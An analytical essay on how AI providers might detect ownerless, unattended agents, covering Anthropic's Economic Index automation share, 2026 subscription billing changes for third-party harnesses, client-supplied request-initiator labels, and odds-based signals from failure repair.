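Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people and businesses use Claude for, includes an automation share for the API. To calculate it, Claude checks a sample of records for five patterns of interaction. Two count as automation: "directive" use, in which someone hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth, and "feedback loops", in which they also give feedback as needed. The other three, which count as augmentation, are learning, working on a task together and asking for feedback on one's own work. Because both automation patterns can involve a person, the automation share is not the share of requests with nobody present.

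Anthropic published the first API figures in September 2025. In January 2026 it published data from November (Anthropic, 2026), and it later published data from a week in February (Anthropic, 2026).

| Data from | Claude API | Claude.ai, the chat app |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 77% automated, 12% augmented | Nearly even |
| November 2025 | About 75% automated | 45% automated, 52% augmented |
| February 2026 | Automation fell sharply | Augmentation rose slightly |

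These categories describe how someone delegates a task. Asking for a paragraph in French and waiting at the screen for it counts as automated use. So does reading a draft email and asking Claude to make it more casual, which Anthropic gives as an example of a feedback loop in a later edition, even though the person is reading the output closely. Conversely, a script that asks Claude to comment on every change to a program might wrongly count as augmentation, because it asks for feedback on somebody's work.

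The method may also inflate the API figure. Anthropic can't link API requests into sessions, so it classifies single pairs of a prompt and a response, some from the middle of a session. A long collaboration could then look like a series of separate instructions.

The February fall in the automation share shows that this measure has little to do with whether a person is present. By then, Claude Code produced a large share of the sampled API traffic. It splits coding work into many small calls, so the share of calls without new human input may well have risen while the automation share fell. Anthropic also reports that augmentation on the API rose only slightly. If automation fell sharply, more records must have matched neither category, perhaps because a small step in a coding session is hard to classify by itself.

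The Index gives some hints about how much work runs unattended. Between November and February, the share of API traffic at least doubled both for sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and for trading, including monitoring markets and positions. Monitoring is well suited to running on a timer. But the later edition found that personal use of the API rises at weekends, as it does in the chat app, though from a lower base. Some of that traffic must follow people's free time, even if many of those people are using an app somebody else built.

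Even interactive tools can need little typing. In the later edition, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A person may have read the finished post carefully in either case, but after the first prompt the Claude Code session gives the provider much less evidence of a human.

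Ant Group found that automated activations triggered 35.8% of tasks. Although this figure comes from one company's platform, it is more relevant to what starts the work than any of Anthropic's percentages. The Index shows that businesses mostly delegate whole tasks through the API, but it doesn't show how many of those tasks run with nobody present.

### Flat prices and timers

A provider that charges by the token has little commercial reason to check whether a person is behind the traffic, because even an ownerless agent pays for everything it uses. A flat monthly subscription gives the provider more reason to check, because it is priced for users who sleep, take breaks and read the answers. An agent that runs every half hour runs 1,440 times in a 30-day month. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) attributes the strain on such plans to software that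 can use up computing resources far faster than people could.

In 2026, Anthropic tried twice to separate the two kinds of use. The first attempt took effect on 4 April. In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), the company told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover third-party harnesses, including OpenClaw. They could instead pay for extra usage or switch to the API. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users could pay up to 50 times as much as before.

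In May, Anthropic announced that it would again support outside harnesses on paid plans, with a separate monthly credit. The code editor company Zed explained to its users that programmatic use would move to the new credit on 15 June. The credit was $20 a month on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. On the Pro plan, an agent that woke every half hour would have used up its credit within the month if each wake cost more than about 1.4 cents.

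Anthropic withdrew this plan just before it was due to start. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) reported the reversal, and Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms it. As of the October update to that help page, the Agent SDK and "claude -p" still draw on the subscription's limits when the user signs in with a plan. Max, Ultra and Team plans also include monthly API credits, which cover the same tools when the user runs them with an API key. Anthropic can therefore count the same unattended nightly script as subscription use or API use, depending on whether the script runs with a plan login or an API key.

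Both attempts classified usage by the software it came from, regardless of whether a person was present. The April email, as copied in the forum thread *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, assured customers that their plans still covered all of Anthropic's own products, including Cowork, which by then had scheduled tasks. A Cowork task that ran every morning with nobody watching was therefore permitted. Under the June plan, a developer typing into Claude Code in Zed's editor would have counted as programmatic use, because the editor reached Claude Code through a protocol for outside tools.

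The April change could still have given Anthropic some evidence about missing owners, much as the Moltbook reset could have. An OpenClaw agent that relied on a subscription stopped getting answers unless its owner had turned on extra usage or supplied an API key. Anthropic also offered a one-time credit that customers had to redeem by 17 April. An account that sent OpenClaw traffic until 4 April, then redeemed the credit and resumed, almost certainly had an attentive owner.

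Accounts that stopped are harder to interpret, since many owners presumably decided that the agent wasn't worth the new price. Anthropic had an advantage over Moltbook here because it could see whether the same subscriber still used the chat app. Continued chatting would show that the person was alive and active, though not that they remembered the agent. This test would not have covered the freelance programmer's agent, which is paid for from a prepaid API balance.

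### Labels that the client supplies

GitHub Copilot receives a more direct signal. *Indicate whether a request is initiated by an agent to Copilot API*, a code change to the Zed editor, adds an X-Initiator header to each request that Zed sends to Copilot. Its value is "user" if Zed classifies the request as started by the user and "agent" otherwise. The header comes close to recording what triggered the request, which Anthropic's request format does not do.

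Such a label could greatly change a bill. Copilot's older pricing counted "premium requests". If it counted only requests marked "user", a developer whose one instruction set off twenty tool calls would use one premium request instead of 21. Zed's code shows that the client supplies the label, but not how GitHub used it in billing.

Who started a request now matters much less to Copilot billing, whatever its role was before. GitHub moved Copilot to usage-based billing on 1 June 2026, charging for input, output and cached tokens, and says premium requests remain only for some individual subscribers on annual plans (GitHub, 2026). Under token billing, a request costs the same whoever started it, so GitHub has one less reason to find out.

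A label of this kind is only as reliable as the program that writes it. The same piece of Zed's code labels the source of each request "vscode-chat", which refers to VS Code, a rival editor. Zed probably does this because Copilot's server accepts that name, and it may be harmless. But anyone who counted requests by this label would attribute Zed's traffic to VS Code.

Harnesses are also likely to mislabel some turns by accident. A harness that labelled every new turn "user" would mislabel heartbeats and the opening instructions given to subagents, and a provider guessing from its own logs might make the same mistake.

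Prices can also bias the labels. If requests from users cost more, clients save money by marking doubtful cases "agent". Metering programmatic use separately has the opposite effect, because a script is then cheaper to run if it passes for a person. Someone could, for example, write a program that types into Claude Code's interactive window instead of calling "claude -p". A provider should therefore give more weight to a label that costs the customer money than to one that saves it.

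Even correct labels would be the same for a well-run company's invoice-sorting job and the programmer's forgotten agent, since both would send only "agent".

### An invoice classifier and a forgotten agent

Suppose a wholesaler runs a classifier at 2:00 every night. It sends about 300 invoices to a model, one per request, and the answers go into the accounting system. Three employees are responsible for the classifier and receive an alert if it fails. The table compares this classifier with the freelance programmer's agent, assuming both have run without trouble for six months before something goes wrong.

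| Signal | Invoice classifier | Ownerless inbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newly typed instructions | None | None |
| Start times | Every night at 2:00 | Every half hour |
| System prompt | Unchanged for six months | Unchanged for six months |
| Console logins | None for six months | None for six months |
| Payments | Succeed | Succeed |
| Requests start to fail | Fixed within days | Same error at every wake |
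| Prompt after the failure | Revised, after some trial requests | Unchanged |
| The model's retirement approaches | Moves to a new model in time | Keeps requesting the old model |
| The provider writes to the account holder | Somebody replies | No reply |

The last four rows separate the two, and each depends on an event that calls for a response. The first five rows don't help. The start times differ, but a responsible team could just as well run a job every half hour.

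A single failure can leave several signs. Suppose a supplier begins sending 90-page scans, too long for the model, and the provider rejects 40 of that night's requests. The alert reaches the team in the morning. Between 9:40 and 11:15, the same key sends 25 requests at uneven intervals, using the same few invoices and several versions of the system prompt. The following night, the job runs with a new prompt and splits long documents into parts. The provider has seen an error, a burst of activity outside the schedule and a lasting change. It could detect much of this from error counts, arrival times and token counts, without keeping any prompts.

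The order matters because each sign is weaker alone. A harness update can change a prompt, and a temporary fault can clear up without help. Software is unlikely to produce a failure, a morning of trials on the failing cases and then a permanent fix by coincidence. An agent that tests and rewrites its own code could do it, though, and such agents will probably become more common.

Many failures never reach the provider. If the accounting system rejects the classifier's answers, the provider sees 300 normal requests with 300 normal responses. The inbox agent's failed tool calls do reach the provider, so the provider may know more about an agent's failures than about those of a simple pipeline with a whole team behind it.

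A team may also know about a failure and choose not to fix it. If only two invoices a night were too long, the team might enter them by hand and leave the software alone for a year, and the provider would see the same two errors every night. A complete stop is a better test of whether anyone is still there, because somebody who needs the output can hardly ignore it.

### Typing or responding

With so much automation, the absence of people is almost uninformative for ordinary traffic. If every ownerless agent looks unattended and only 10% of agents with owners do, an unattended appearance multiplies the odds that an agent is ownerless by 10. The multiplier falls to 2.5 if 40% of agents with owners look unattended, and to 1.25 if 80% do. Each new scheduling product raises the share of agents with owners that look unattended, which makes the signal weaker.

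Providers can check whether anyone responds when something breaks, rather than whether anyone is typing. Suppose that 90% of owners fix a complete failure within two weeks, and that 5% of ownerless agents recover without help in that time. A failure that lasts longer than two weeks then multiplies the odds that the agent is ownerless by 9.5. More automation doesn't by itself weaken this evidence, because the owners of unattended pipelines still have reason to repair them.

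This second position seems better, but false alarms would remain a problem. If 1.25% of unattended agents are ownerless, as in the earlier example, then about 11% of the agents still broken after two weeks would be ownerless. Among agents with two separate unrepaired failures, such as an expired inbox password in April and a retired model in June, the figure would rise to about 53% if owners responded to each failure independently. They often wouldn't, because an owner who has lost interest in an agent would ignore both.

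Repairing an agent shows that somebody wants its output, but an agent can have an owner who doesn't want it. Someone might leave a newsletter agent broken for months and still switch it off within the hour if it began sending insults to customers. A test based on repairs would count this agent as abandoned, although its owner would still do what matters most, which is to stop it from causing harm.

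The test also works only when something breaks. If failures that need a person happen only about twice a year, an agent can easily go six months without one. Hosted products may make these failures rarer, since the provider maintains the machine and may choose the model. Routers that switch to a working model and agents that repair themselves have a similar effect. These improvements help customers, but they also let more ownerless agents pass as maintained ones.

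A provider could test whether anyone still maintains a pipeline by rejecting requests for an old model for one hour, some weeks before retiring it, and watching which customers then update their settings. This would mainly harm customers who are doing nothing wrong. To test the invoice classifier, the provider would have to reject its requests at 2:00, when the team is asleep, and the wholesaler could lose a night's work. The forgotten agent would be barely affected, because it would try again at the next half hour.
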